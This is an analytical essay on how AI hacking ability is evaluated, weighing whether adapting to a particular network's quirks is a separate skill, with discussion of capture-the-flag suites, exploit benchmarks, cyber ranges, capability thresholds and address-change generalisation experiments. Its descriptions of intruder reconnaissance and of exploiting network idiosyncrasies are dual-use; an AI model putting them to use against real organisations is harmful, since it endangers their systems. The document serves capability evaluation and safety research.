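# Environment-Specific Adaptation in Evaluations of AI Hacking Ability

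## How AI hacking ability is tested

Evaluations of AI hacking ability test how well an AI model can find security flaws in computer systems or break into them. AI companies and government institutes use the results to judge how much damage a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted outside its instructions. Most of these tests use generic targets that represent a type of problem, such as a puzzle server, a documented software flaw or a standard practice network. A real intruder faces a particular organisation's network, with its own layout and forgotten machines. It is unclear whether finding and using such local details is a separate ability or just general hacking skill in a new setting. The answer depends a good deal on what the existing tests measure.

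### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model that acts in a loop, running a command, reading the result and choosing the next action. The software around the model, called the scaffold (or "harness" by some developers), gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

A test result depends on both the model and its scaffold, and changing the scaffold can change the score a lot. According to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold, though the gap later narrowed. More recently, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, with an elaborate scaffold and 66% with the standard one (Fortune, 2026).

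A score also depends on the token budget, which is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write in one attempt. The budget is a rough measure of computing effort. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on short tasks and 100 million per run in a simulated network. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An agent with a small budget may fail because it ran out of tokens before it had explored enough, and the score alone doesn't show whether that happened.

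### Why test before release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and AISI notes that the developer can no longer withdraw it. With a closed model, the company keeps control but still has to decide which safeguards to build and who gets access. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring dangerous abilities during development and before deployment, and to holding back highly capable models until it has sufficiently reduced the risks.

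Governments want the information for their own planning and so that defenders can repair their systems before similar abilities spread. There are also legal reasons. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI often has only a short time with a model before its release. This favours tests that a computer can grade.

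### The kinds of test, from quizzes to live systems

Knowledge questions are the least realistic kind of test. The testers set the questions and marking scheme in advance, and the score is the share of answers that graders accept. The model has no machine to attack, so a high score shows that it knows about hacking but not whether it can hack. Much AI evaluation took this form in 2023, according to Ghanem, but AISI's cyber team largely skipped knowledge questions and started with puzzles.

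The puzzles are capture-the-flag challenges, a format that comes from human hacking competitions. Designers build a vulnerable server and hide a string of text, the flag, on it. The server, its weakness and the flag all stay fixed. The agent succeeds if it returns the flag. Grading is easy and objective but all-or-nothing, so testers who want to know how far an agent got have to add checkpoints or read its logs. Solving times from public competitions provide a free human baseline. Solutions to these challenges are also widely published online, and a model may have been trained on them.

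Ghanem's larger complaint was about what the puzzles leave out. The puzzles mostly run on Linux servers, and a typical one has a handful of software containers that can all connect to one another, with few false leads and no monitoring to avoid. They require very little reconnaissance, partly because human players would find it "incredibly boring". Yet Ghanem thought these tedious parts were probably among the bottlenecks most worth measuring. They are also where an intruder learns what a particular network is like.

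Tests on known flaws use a version of real software that has a documented security flaw. Some require the agent to reproduce the flaw by finding an input that triggers it. Others require it to build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. ExploitBench is a test of the second kind, with 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the set-up. The agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. An automatic grader checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The agent has five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if it runs such code in any of them. Otherwise, its score is the fraction of milestones it reached across the five attempts. The final result is the average score over the 41 flaws.

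ExploitGym has 869 challenges and gives no partial credit. The agent must retrieve a freshly generated flag from the target, and a second AI agent must confirm that it used the intended flaw. This rule guards against cheating and lucky accidents, but it also gives no credit to an agent that finds a different way in, even though finding one is central to attacking a real network.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks of connected machines on which people can safely test attack or defence. The agent has to move through the network towards a goal, and testers commonly count the steps it completes along a route set by the designers. AISI's ranges give the agent a foothold, meaning initial access to the network, so they do not measure whether it could have got in unaided. Those that simulate company networks resemble the problem of learning a particular environment more closely than any puzzle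 does.

The most realistic tests use real systems. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, runs FrontierCyber, a suite of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testers choose the product and give the agent an objective they can verify, but they don't plant a flaw or mark out a path.

OpenAI's experts did something similar with a browser and an operating system. They supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, the model broke into the browser, but the experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Adapting the attack to the public release took another 12 hours, OpenAI reported.

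These are real products, but they are tested in a laboratory rather than on live networks with people working on them. Attacking a browser is far more realistic than solving a puzzle. But a browser is much the same on every computer that runs it, so the test can still be generic, requiring no knowledge of a particular organisation.

### AISI's narrow tasks

The institute's suite of "narrow" tasks is a good example of generic testing. In spring 2026 it held 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation, cryptography, and finding and exploiting flaws, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarised it. All are capture-the-flag tasks, according to The Decoder, and AISI built the advanced ones with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular.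 The suite had grown to 96 by the middle of the year. For comparisons over time AISI uses a subset of 70, with five attempts at each task:

| Tier | Typical human background | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical training, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

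The labels are approximate. In its earlier trends report, AISI put apprentice level at less than a year of experience. The subset has only eight expert tasks, so one task can change the expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

According to Digital Watch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of expert-level tasks in the advanced part of the suite, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Such figures are useful for tracking progress on separate skills. But the tiers rank tasks by the expertise a human would need, not by how much the agent must find out during the task. For example, a cryptography problem can require a decade of training even when the problem statement includes all the information needed to solve it.

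### Capability thresholds

Companies use capability thresholds to decide how to act on test results. A threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity, "High" and "Critical".

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is rated High if it removes existing limits on the scale of hacking operations. It might do so by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (hardened means strengthened against attack), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

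A model meets the Critical level if it can, without human intervention, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also meets the level if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated these conditions in August, as did the Astra system card in September. By then, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

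High and Critical both refer to hardened targets, but the words "real-world" appear only under Critical, so a sufficiently well-defended simulation could arguably count towards High. In December 2025, OpenAI described High more plainly as attacks on "well-defended systems" or meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. Neither level's definition mentions adapting to a particular network, although it is hard to see how an agent given only a goal could complete an attack on a defended organisation without doing so.

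Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) justifies the rating by saying that the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That matches the condition about unknown flaws, for which the browser and operating-system trials are directly relevant. OpenAI published less evidence about novel attacks against a whole organisation. The word "hardened" is also somewhat loosely defined. OpenAI applied it to the browser and operating system that Astra broke, while Irregular, testing the same model, saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target.

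### How far models have outgrown the generic tests

Scores on tests of AI hacking ability have risen considerably, but unevenly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired that test and CVE-Bench, a test on known flaws, because both were saturated. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect, where a test is so easy that different agents all score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them. AISI had run into the problem too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in a limited version of AISI's narrow suite, even at 2.5 million tokens per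 task.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that memory may have inflated the result. In one case, the model failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and got in through that. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol 11.5%, according to OpenAI figures collected in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new score measures how often the model ran its own code on the target and gives no credit for lesser milestones, so memory alone does not explain the gap between 100% and 39%.

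Memorization does not explain every high score either. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering on 19 privately developed programs that should not have been in any training data, and Astra solved 99.2% of the benchmark's challenges within four attempts.

On other tests, models still score well below the maximum. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. On FrontierCyber it solved 86 of the 226 challenges, up from 34 for Sol, and neither model solved any in the hardest group. Scores vary even among Irregular's short, well-defined tasks. Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, where Sol already had 94%, but only 52% in evading detection, one point more than Sol.

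## What counts as adapting to a particular environment

Environment-specific adaptation means inferring an environment's idiosyncrasies and using them to reach a goal there. Idiosyncrasies are facts that no textbook or manual could supply, such as a server name that means something only to the network's administrators. Every organisation's network has them, and an intruder can only learn them from the network itself.

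### Inference and use

An agent can fail to infer an idiosyncrasy, or infer it and fail to use it. Suppose that a company's internal wiki has a note that payroll moved to a new server last year, while a log shows the old server still connecting to the new one every night. An agent has to combine the two to work out that the old server matters. If it does, it has inferred an idiosyncrasy, and if it changes its plan as a result, it has used one. Another agent might record the connection in its notes but carry on with the routine it would follow anywhere, which is inference without use. If the testers tell the agent about the old server, they are measuring only whether it uses the information.

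You usually can't tell from a final score whether an agent that never reached its goal missed the important fact or found it and didn't know what to do with it.

Idiosyncrasies fall roughly into six kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Names and addresses | The customer database sits on a server named after the founder's dog |
| Layout | Warehouse computers can reach the accounts department, but not the other way round |
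| Configuration and trust between machines | A test server accepts anyone who has already logged in to the main one |
| Custom software | A former employee wrote the ordering system |
| People's habits | The night shift shares one account |
| Physical processes | A pump has to run for ten minutes before a valve can open |

Some facts about an environment are much harder to learn than others. An agent can often discover an address with a single command, but custom software may have no public documentation, and people's habits may become clear only after days of watching. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a suite of simulated, multi-stage attacks that combines several kinds of these facts. The networks include outdated and misconfigured systems, and the simulated employees vary in how careful they are, depending on their role. In some scenarios, the agent must find login credentials in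 a recorded meeting.

### How it differs from other abilities

General technical skills, such as reading code or breaking weak encryption, are those an agent could use on any network. Adaptation depends on them, since an agent must be able to read a configuration file to learn much from it. Scores for general skill and adaptation should therefore rise together to some extent even if the two are separate abilities, which makes them hard to distinguish in data.

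Persistence is the ability to stay on track through a long task. Irregular groups it with adaptation under the name "orchestration", which covers maintaining a plan, taking in new information, and choosing techniques to suit the context. Persistence and adaptation often occur together, but they don't have to. A long attack on a network with a completely standard design takes persistence but very little adaptation, and a short attack can depend on a single unusual fact.

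Adaptation also differs from finding new flaws in widely used software, because what an agent learns by adapting to one company's network is mostly useless elsewhere. A flaw in a common component can affect many systems, which Irregular's *FrontierCyber* treats as a strength of the benchmark. OpenAI's browser trial also produced something new that was not particular to one organisation.

A model may also recall a target it saw in training. Irregular acknowledges that success on a documented flaw can mix reasoning and adaptation with memory. Capturing the flag proves that the agent succeeded, but not how. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) raises this problem with CTF-Dojo, a collection of 658 challenges for training agents, in which runs are verified by the flag alone and nobody examines how the agent got it.

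Evaluators usually deal with memorised solutions by building new environments and keeping them private, as Irregular does for CyScenarioBench. But a new network can still be typical, and a model that has read about thousands of company networks might guess most of the layout correctly and have little left to infer.

### Hard cases

If designers change only the addresses in a standard practice network, the new addresses are idiosyncrasies, so finding them counts as adaptation, but barely. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a scheme for rating the difficulty of simulated attacks, includes a 0-to-10 scale for how widely the attacker has to search. A task that supplies the exact address scores 0, and one that takes a single query of a single source scores 1. Failure on the changed network would be more informative than success, because it would suggest that the agent had been relying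 on memory of the old one. Researchers have tested agents on networks changed in this way.

Attacking ordinary software with an odd configuration is a clearer case of adaptation. A model's training may cover a product thoroughly but can't cover how one particular administrator set it up. Irregular notes that enabling a service or changing one setting can create or remove an attack path.

An agent has adapted to a particular environment only if its actions would not have worked without the environment's peculiarities. Breaking into a network with a standard method does not count, however unusual the network is. Testers who build a peculiar environment therefore also have to check that success depended on the peculiar part. Weak adaptation gives defenders only limited reassurance, because an agent that tries standard methods on enough networks will still get into the badly defended ones.

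### The argument for a separate measure

The case for measuring adaptation separately rests on the well-supported premise that real organisations differ in ways that matter to attackers. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, which presents an earlier scheme for rating work on software flaws, uses the Heartbleed flaw as an example. Heartbleed's difficulty depends on which server uses the faulty code, what the attacker knows about it and what the attacker wants, so nobody can rate the flaw by itself. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about whole networks, where an attacker begins without knowing the layout, which machines have flaws or how many flaws there are.

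None of this shows how often such differences decide the outcome of an attack. Organisations buy the same products and make the same mistakes with them, and the more they do so, the less an attacker needs to adapt.

The next premise, that generic tests remove these differences, holds only to varying degrees. It is largely true of puzzles, which designers construct for the purpose rather than draw from working systems, as *AgentLSD* (2026) observes. Liu and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks operate under a "presumption of guilt", meaning that the agent can assume its target is vulnerable. The premise is less true of FrontierCyber, which keeps real products with realistic configurations. Even so, Irregular judges ability from the whole suite rather than from single challenges, partly because one result can reflect "environment-specific detail". A measure of adaptation needs to capture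 that detail, which is noise in a general measure of hacking ability.

Generic scores may therefore misstate the risk from a model. Irregular has made the most developed public case for this. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* argues that single-task tests are useful but cannot capture real attacks, which require chaining many tasks, and calls for tests that are "deeper, broader, and more realistic". The company adds in its account of CyScenarioBench that models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they must sequence them or recover from their own errors. It concludes that task-only tests underestimate the risk.

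That conclusion doesn't fit the example well. If a model passes the parts but fails the whole, its task scores overestimate what it can do. Scores could also underestimate a model's ability, because real networks contain careless mistakes that puzzle designers leave out, and an agent that notices them could do better there than on the puzzles. "Misstate" seems the right word, because the direction of the error is an open question.

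Irregular also has a commercial interest in this argument, because it builds the kind of test it recommends. It says that OpenAI and Anthropic use its suite. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but outsiders can't check how much adaptation the scenarios require, because Irregular keeps them private to stop models from memorising them. Irregular concedes that simulated environments cannot fully reproduce the complexity and human factors of real ones.

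The argument also has a gap. Even if both premises are true, a separate measure is useful only if some models with higher generic scores are worse at adapting than models with lower ones. Otherwise, generic scores would still rank models correctly by risk, and testers would only need to work out what a given score means in practice.

### What evidence would show a separate ability

Psychologists have faced this problem for about a century, because it is easy to name a new mental trait and write a test for it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out two requirements for such a test. Its results should agree with those from other ways of measuring the same trait (convergent validity), and they should not agree too closely with the results of tests of other traits (discriminant validity). A test without discriminant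 validity may only measure something that existing tests already measure.

Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failed test was the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. R. L. Thorndike had compared its subtests with those of a test of general mental alertness. In the six subtests that Campbell and Fiske reproduced, the three social ones correlated with each other at between 0.23 and 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement, and with the mental alertness subtests at between 0.29 and 0.48. The social subtests agreed with the mental alertness subtests at least as well as they agreed with each other, so there was little reason to believe in a separate social intelligence.

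Campbell and Fiske also warned that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. They proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. For AI agents, two differently built tests of adaptation, such as a simulated company and a real product in an unusual set-up, would have to rank models in much the same order and agree with each other more than either agrees with generic tests. If every test of adaptation were also a very long task, the tests might agree only because they all measure persistence. A low correlation with generic scores isn't enough either, because a test that produced random scores would also have one.

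There is some reason to expect a new measure to fail. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among tests of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings on tests with different labels often correlated as strongly as rankings on tests with the same label. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, mattered more than a shared subject.

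Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. For each suitable pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that assumed a single underlying ability and another that assumed a separate ability for each benchmark, then checked which better predicted a held-out fifth of the answers. If assuming two abilities doesn't improve the predictions, the results give no reason to believe that the benchmarks measure separate abilities. The same comparison could in principle apply to adaptation and generic hacking skill. However, Desai and colleagues included only tasks that an AI model completes in a single reply, which excludes agents exploring a network. Their results are therefore a reason for caution, but they don't settle whether adaptation and generic hacking skill are separate abilities.

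A model can have some hacking abilities and lack others. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* reports that the developers of CAIBench, a collection of more than 10,000 security tasks, found that a model's security knowledge does not translate into an ability to attack or defend. Whether the ability to adapt is also distinct from the ability to attack is a subtler question.

Controlled changes give more direct evidence of adaptation to a particular environment than correlations across models do. Correlations may not be the best guide because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, and this alone makes most tests appear to agree. *AgentLSD* points out that puzzles suit controlled changes well, since a designer can keep the weakness, the solution and the flag the same while changing one other detail. If two agents do equally well on the original and one does much worse after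 the change, general skill is a poor explanation for the gap.

### Whether existing frameworks score it

None of the best-known published frameworks appears to give an agent a separate score for environment-specific adaptation, though several come close.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided attacks into phases in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) and asked where AI would cut attackers' costs the most. They found that existing tests neglect reconnaissance, the phase in which an attacker gathers information. A reconnaissance score would not measure adaptation alone, because the real uses of AI they catalogued under this phase include looking up publicly reported flaws, which isn't specific to one organisation, as well as studying a target's infrastructure. Their own trial used 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular.

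OCCULT, a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, has a dimension called "reasoning power". It covers perception of the environment, planning, revising actions and generalising to new tasks, according to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*. Perception is close to the inference half of adaptation, but the main results that Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) report in *OCCULT* are for whole benchmarks. On one of these, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the model DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of questions correctly.

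PACEbench separates the difficulty of a flaw from the complexity of the environment. It has 17 tasks with one vulnerable machine each, which Liu and colleagues rated by how many human practitioners solved them. Other tasks mix vulnerable machines with secure ones, and telling them apart takes some inference. But these environments vary in the number of machines and flaws, and the secure machines run common applications such as WordPress, so the added complexity does not make the network more unusual.

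AISI reports results for its narrow tasks and its cyber ranges separately. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. This could be a sign of weaker adaptation, but it could equally be a sign of weaker persistence, because the ranges also take much longer.

SOLVE+ comes closest to separating inference from use. It rates six abilities separately, and within reconnaissance it has one score for how widely the attacker must search, one for how hard the information is to find and one for how hard it is to use. The first two resemble inference and the third resembles use. However, these scores describe the test, not the agent, because the test's designers assign them before any model attempts it, by judging how hard the work would be for a human.

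The combined score also hides most of the detail. For each step of an attack, Irregular takes five of the abilities, with difficulties c₁ to c₅, and calculates

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4).

A step's score depends mostly on the hardest ability it requires. A step that needs only an exploit of difficulty 8 scores 8.0. Adding reconnaissance of difficulty 6, which on Irregular's scale means gathering information from many sources across several environments, raises the score only to about 8.1. Irregular therefore reports a profile of every step alongside the total. A tester can see from the profile that an agent stopped at a step with difficult reconnaissance, but not whether the agent failed to find the information or failed to use it.

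## What happens when only the network's addresses change

If two networks differ only in their addresses, an agent that understands one should do about as well on the other, because the machines, their flaws and the routes between them are the same. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this with several kinds of attacking agent. Success on the new addresses ranged from 0% to 95%.

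The network with new addresses is a held-out environment, meaning that the testers use it only for testing, not for training. The seen-to-unseen drop is an agent's success rate on the networks it trained on minus its success rate on the held-out network.

### Earlier work on unfamiliar layouts

Much of the earlier research was on agents that learned to defend a network by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). Researchers often trained and tested these agents on the same network. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call the resulting problem environmental overfitting, in which an agent learns one environment so thoroughly that it cannot cope with another. This does no harm in chess, where the board never changes, but computer networks change all the time.

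The problem came partly from how agents received information about the network. A typical early agent received a fixed list of numbers in which each position always described the same machine. Listing the machines in a different order changed what each position described, so what the agent had learned no longer applied. King and colleagues note that reordering alone can make such an agent perform no better than one acting at random.

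In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) entered six defenders in the second CAGE Challenge, a public contest to protect a simulated company network of 13 machines. A perfect score is zero, and penalties lower it. Their best entry came second with −57.1. They then tested their defenders on slightly altered networks to see how much their scores would drop. Swapping two important servers lowered the best entry's score to −172.3, while giving the attacker some extra routes lowered it only to −71.2.

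The entries' ranking also changed. When the team swapped four office computers, the entry that had come tenth in the contest scored −95.2, while the second-placed entry scored −166.2. Scores on the familiar network were a poor guide to which defender would cope best with the change, although Wolk and colleagues suspect that the tenth-placed entry found a more resilient strategy by chance. They also thought swapped machines were less likely in practice than unknown routes, because defenders usually know something about the machines they own.

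Later designs treat a network as a collection of connected objects, so the agent can apply what it has learned about one machine to any similar machine. Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, trained defending agents of this kind on a 13-machine version of the CAGE network and tested them, without further training, on versions with 10 to 16 machines. A conventional agent cannot run when the number of machines changes. The most reliable of the new agents got through 31% of rounds without a penalty, averaged over all the sizes. A set of seven conventional agents, each trained for one size, did so in 39%, so knowing the particular network still helped.

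The gap almost disappeared in a simpler simulator. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, trained one defender on random 10-machine networks and another on random 40-machine networks. Both scored 97.6 out of 100 on new 40-machine networks. But the simulator describes each machine by only two values, how vulnerable it is and whether the attacker controls it, and the defender does not see how the machines connect, so there is very little to learn about any one network. A defender can do well on unfamiliar networks by using the same routine on all of them, without adapting to any.

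Another remedy is to train on many layouts and attackers, which *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) combines with a graph-based design. These studies often vary several features at once, so it is unclear exactly which changes cause the trouble. Ondřej and colleagues made this criticism and designed their experiment to address it.

### One network with six sets of addresses

The experiment uses NetSecGame, a simulator in which agents attack or defend a small company network. The network has four subnetworks and 11 machines: five employee machines, five company servers, and an outside server that the attacker controls. A firewall lets the employee machines reach only three of the company's servers. The agent starts on a random employee machine and has 100 steps to find valuable data on a server and send it out.

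It has five types of action, which are scanning a network, listing a machine's services, looking for data, exploiting a service and copying data out. Each action also needs details, such as which machine to act from and which to act on. With N machines, M subnetworks, S services and D items of data, the number of possible actions is

NM + 2N² + NS + N²D.

With 11 machines, 4 subnetworks, 13 services and 5 data items, there are 44 possible scans, 242 searches across the two kinds, 143 exploits and 605 copying actions, for a total of 1,034. Far fewer actions are available at any moment, because an agent can only act on things it has already discovered.

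The researchers made six versions of this network, which differ only in their addresses. They used five to train the agents that needed training and the sixth to test all the agents.

The agents take four broad approaches:

- Agents with learned value functions estimate how much reward each action will bring and choose the highest. The DQN agent describes each option with 12 numbers, none of which is an address. The DDQN agent converts a full text description of the situation, including addresses, into a long list of numbers known as an embedding.
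- The conceptual agent uses role-based abstraction. Hand-written rules replace each address with a label based on what the machine does, such as "host with port 22 open". The agent learns which labels to act on, and the rules translate its choice back into a real address.
- MAML and Reptile agents learn at test time. Their training aims to produce an agent that can adjust to a new network after a little practice. MAML had 150 practice attempts on the held-out network before the 350 that counted.
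- Prompted language models read a description of the situation and reply with an action. The ReAct agent uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and receives the rules, examples of valid actions and a record of its last ten moves. It has no training in the game. In the LLM-BERT agent, the same model analyses the situation, but smaller models choose the action. The researchers trained those smaller models on records of ReAct playing the five training networks.

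### Success on the held-out network

Ondřej and colleagues also ran a random agent, which picks any valid action, for comparison.

| Agent | Approach | Success on held-out network | Average steps (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No strategy | 6.0% | 98 |
| DDQN | Learned values, with addresses | 0% | 100 |
| DQN (two versions) | Learned values, without addresses | 2.1% and 3.1% | 99 and 98 |
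| Reptile | Learning at test time | 2.8% | 99 |
| MAML | Learning at test time | 40.0% | 85 |
| LLM-BERT | Language model with smaller trained models | 51.6% | 58 |
| Conceptual | Role-based abstraction | 65.5% | 67 |
| ReAct | Prompted language model | 95.1% | 31 |

The DDQN agent is the clearest case of apparent memorisation. It won every time in training and never on the held-out network. When the researchers plotted its embeddings for the same network under four address ranges, the points fell into four separate clusters, so the agent represented situations quite differently even when only the addresses had changed. However, the researchers elsewhere give the agent's success on a seen network as zero. If that figure is right, the agent had not learned a winning strategy that a change of addresses could disrupt.

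The DQN result is harder to explain. Its two versions won 25% and 35% of the time when trained and tested on a single network, but only 2% to 3% of the time on a sixth network after training on five others. The agent never receives an address as input, so it is hard to see how new addresses could have caused the drop. The cause may instead have been training on five networks in turn. Failure after an address change therefore suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it.

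MAML did much better than DQN with almost the same 12 input numbers, though it also had 100,000 training attempts to DQN's 5,000. Reptile had the same inputs as MAML and was also allowed to practise on the held-out network, yet it did worse than the random agent. So the chance to practise at test time isn't enough without a training method that makes good use of it.

With the addresses changed, the conceptual agent won 65.5% of the time, after 331,000 training attempts. Four of its five training runs had ended with success above 95%, so its success rate fell by about 30 percentage points even though its labels contain no addresses. Several machines can fit the same label, and the agent then typically picks one at random. This is a known weakness, but the agent did the same in training, so it doesn't obviously explain the drop.

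ReAct won 250 of its 263 attempts, averaging 28 steps per win. In 12 of its 13 losses, it reached the limit on invalid actions. Its success rate was 95%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Ondřej and colleagues report the rate as 95% ± 22 and take the wide spread as a sign of instability, but any yes-or-no outcome with a 95% success rate has a standard deviation of about 22 points.

A better reason for doubt is that ReAct's success varied substantially across the other five networks, which also differ only in their addresses. If addresses didn't affect the agent, its success shouldn't vary that much. When discussing the agent's pace, the researchers suggest that new addresses change the wording and order of the available actions, which may influence the model's choice.

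### A small drop is different from a high success rate

LLM-BERT won 52.2% of its attacks on a training network and 51.6% on the held-out one, a drop of 0.6 points. The conceptual agent's win rate dropped about 30 points, but it still won 65.5% of its attacks on the held-out network, about 14 points more than LLM-BERT. Comparing only the drops would make LLM-BERT look far better at handling new addresses.

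The drop measures how much an agent loses when the network changes, so it is useful for finding out whether the agent relied on details of the old one. Someone worried about attacks on a new network needs to know the success rate after the change, because an agent may have a small drop only because it performed poorly before. The random agent is the extreme case, since its choices don't depend on addresses and it wins only 6% of the time.

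LLM-BERT won only slightly less often on the held-out network than on the training network, but its winning attacks took an average of 29 steps, up from 13. The extra steps would matter on a network where someone was watching.

The drop has no clear meaning for ReAct, because the agent didn't train on any of the six networks and all of them were equally new to it. The underlying language model's training data may still have included text about the simulator, which has been on GitHub since 2023. Holding out one set of addresses doesn't rule that out.

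### How far the result goes

Coping with new addresses takes little adaptation, because the simulator lists each address as soon as the agent discovers it. Even ReAct's 95% is therefore weak evidence that it could adapt to a network with an unusual layout or custom software.

The simulator is also abstract. Nobody defends the network, and exploiting a service takes one action, whereas on a real machine it might take hours. The agent is given a list of five action types, which already outlines roughly how an attack should go. Success in simulation doesn't establish that a strategy would work in an emulated network running real software. Ondřej and colleagues acknowledge that they used one scenario and very few unseen address ranges.

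The agents did not compete on equal terms either. MAML could practise on the target, and DDQN received the full list of possible actions in advance. ReAct drew on a language model's general training but needed much more computation per decision. The conceptual agent had rules that filtered out pointless actions and rewards tailored to its training. Its designers also decided beforehand that addresses don't matter, so they did part of the adapting themselves. The researchers present the experiment as a comparison of complete designs, and it can't show that prompting as such is better than abstraction.

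Some independent evidence suggests that language models handle superficial changes well. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 hacking puzzles that leading models could already solve and rewrote the code without changing the solution. They tested 13 model configurations on 24 versions of each puzzle. Average success was 96% when the researchers changed names in the code and added meaningless comments. It fell to 56% when they changed names and also inserted a mixture of useless loops, conditions, functions and comments. It was below 30% when they used a tool that encrypts text and compresses the code.

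The models evidently didn't depend much on familiar names. The larger drops are harder to interpret, because disguised code takes work to decipher. Honarvar and colleagues found that models used their tools much more on the heavily altered puzzles, which suggests that the changes made the task harder as well as less familiar.

### Generating many versions of a network

Results from a single held-out network are weak evidence about unfamiliar networks in general, and building more networks by hand is slow. Several projects now generate networks automatically.

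In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 1,148 cyber ranges from 287 attack routes. Each route passes through three vulnerable machines and appears in four networks, which range from having almost no other machines to having several dozen. The researchers accepted a network only after an AI agent with instructions for each flaw had completed the whole attack. About 62% of candidates passed. This check ensures that the accepted networks can be solved, but it also favours networks that suit that agent.

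Because the route stays the same, any difference between the four versions should come from the surrounding machines. The researchers told the agents which services to target and which known flaws they had, then measured how often they completed the route:

| Model | About 7 visible machines | About 50 visible machines | Drop in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 50.2% | 10.6 | 17% |
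| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 36.0% | 10.1 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 30.6% | 10.3 | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 19.2% | 9.8 | 34% |

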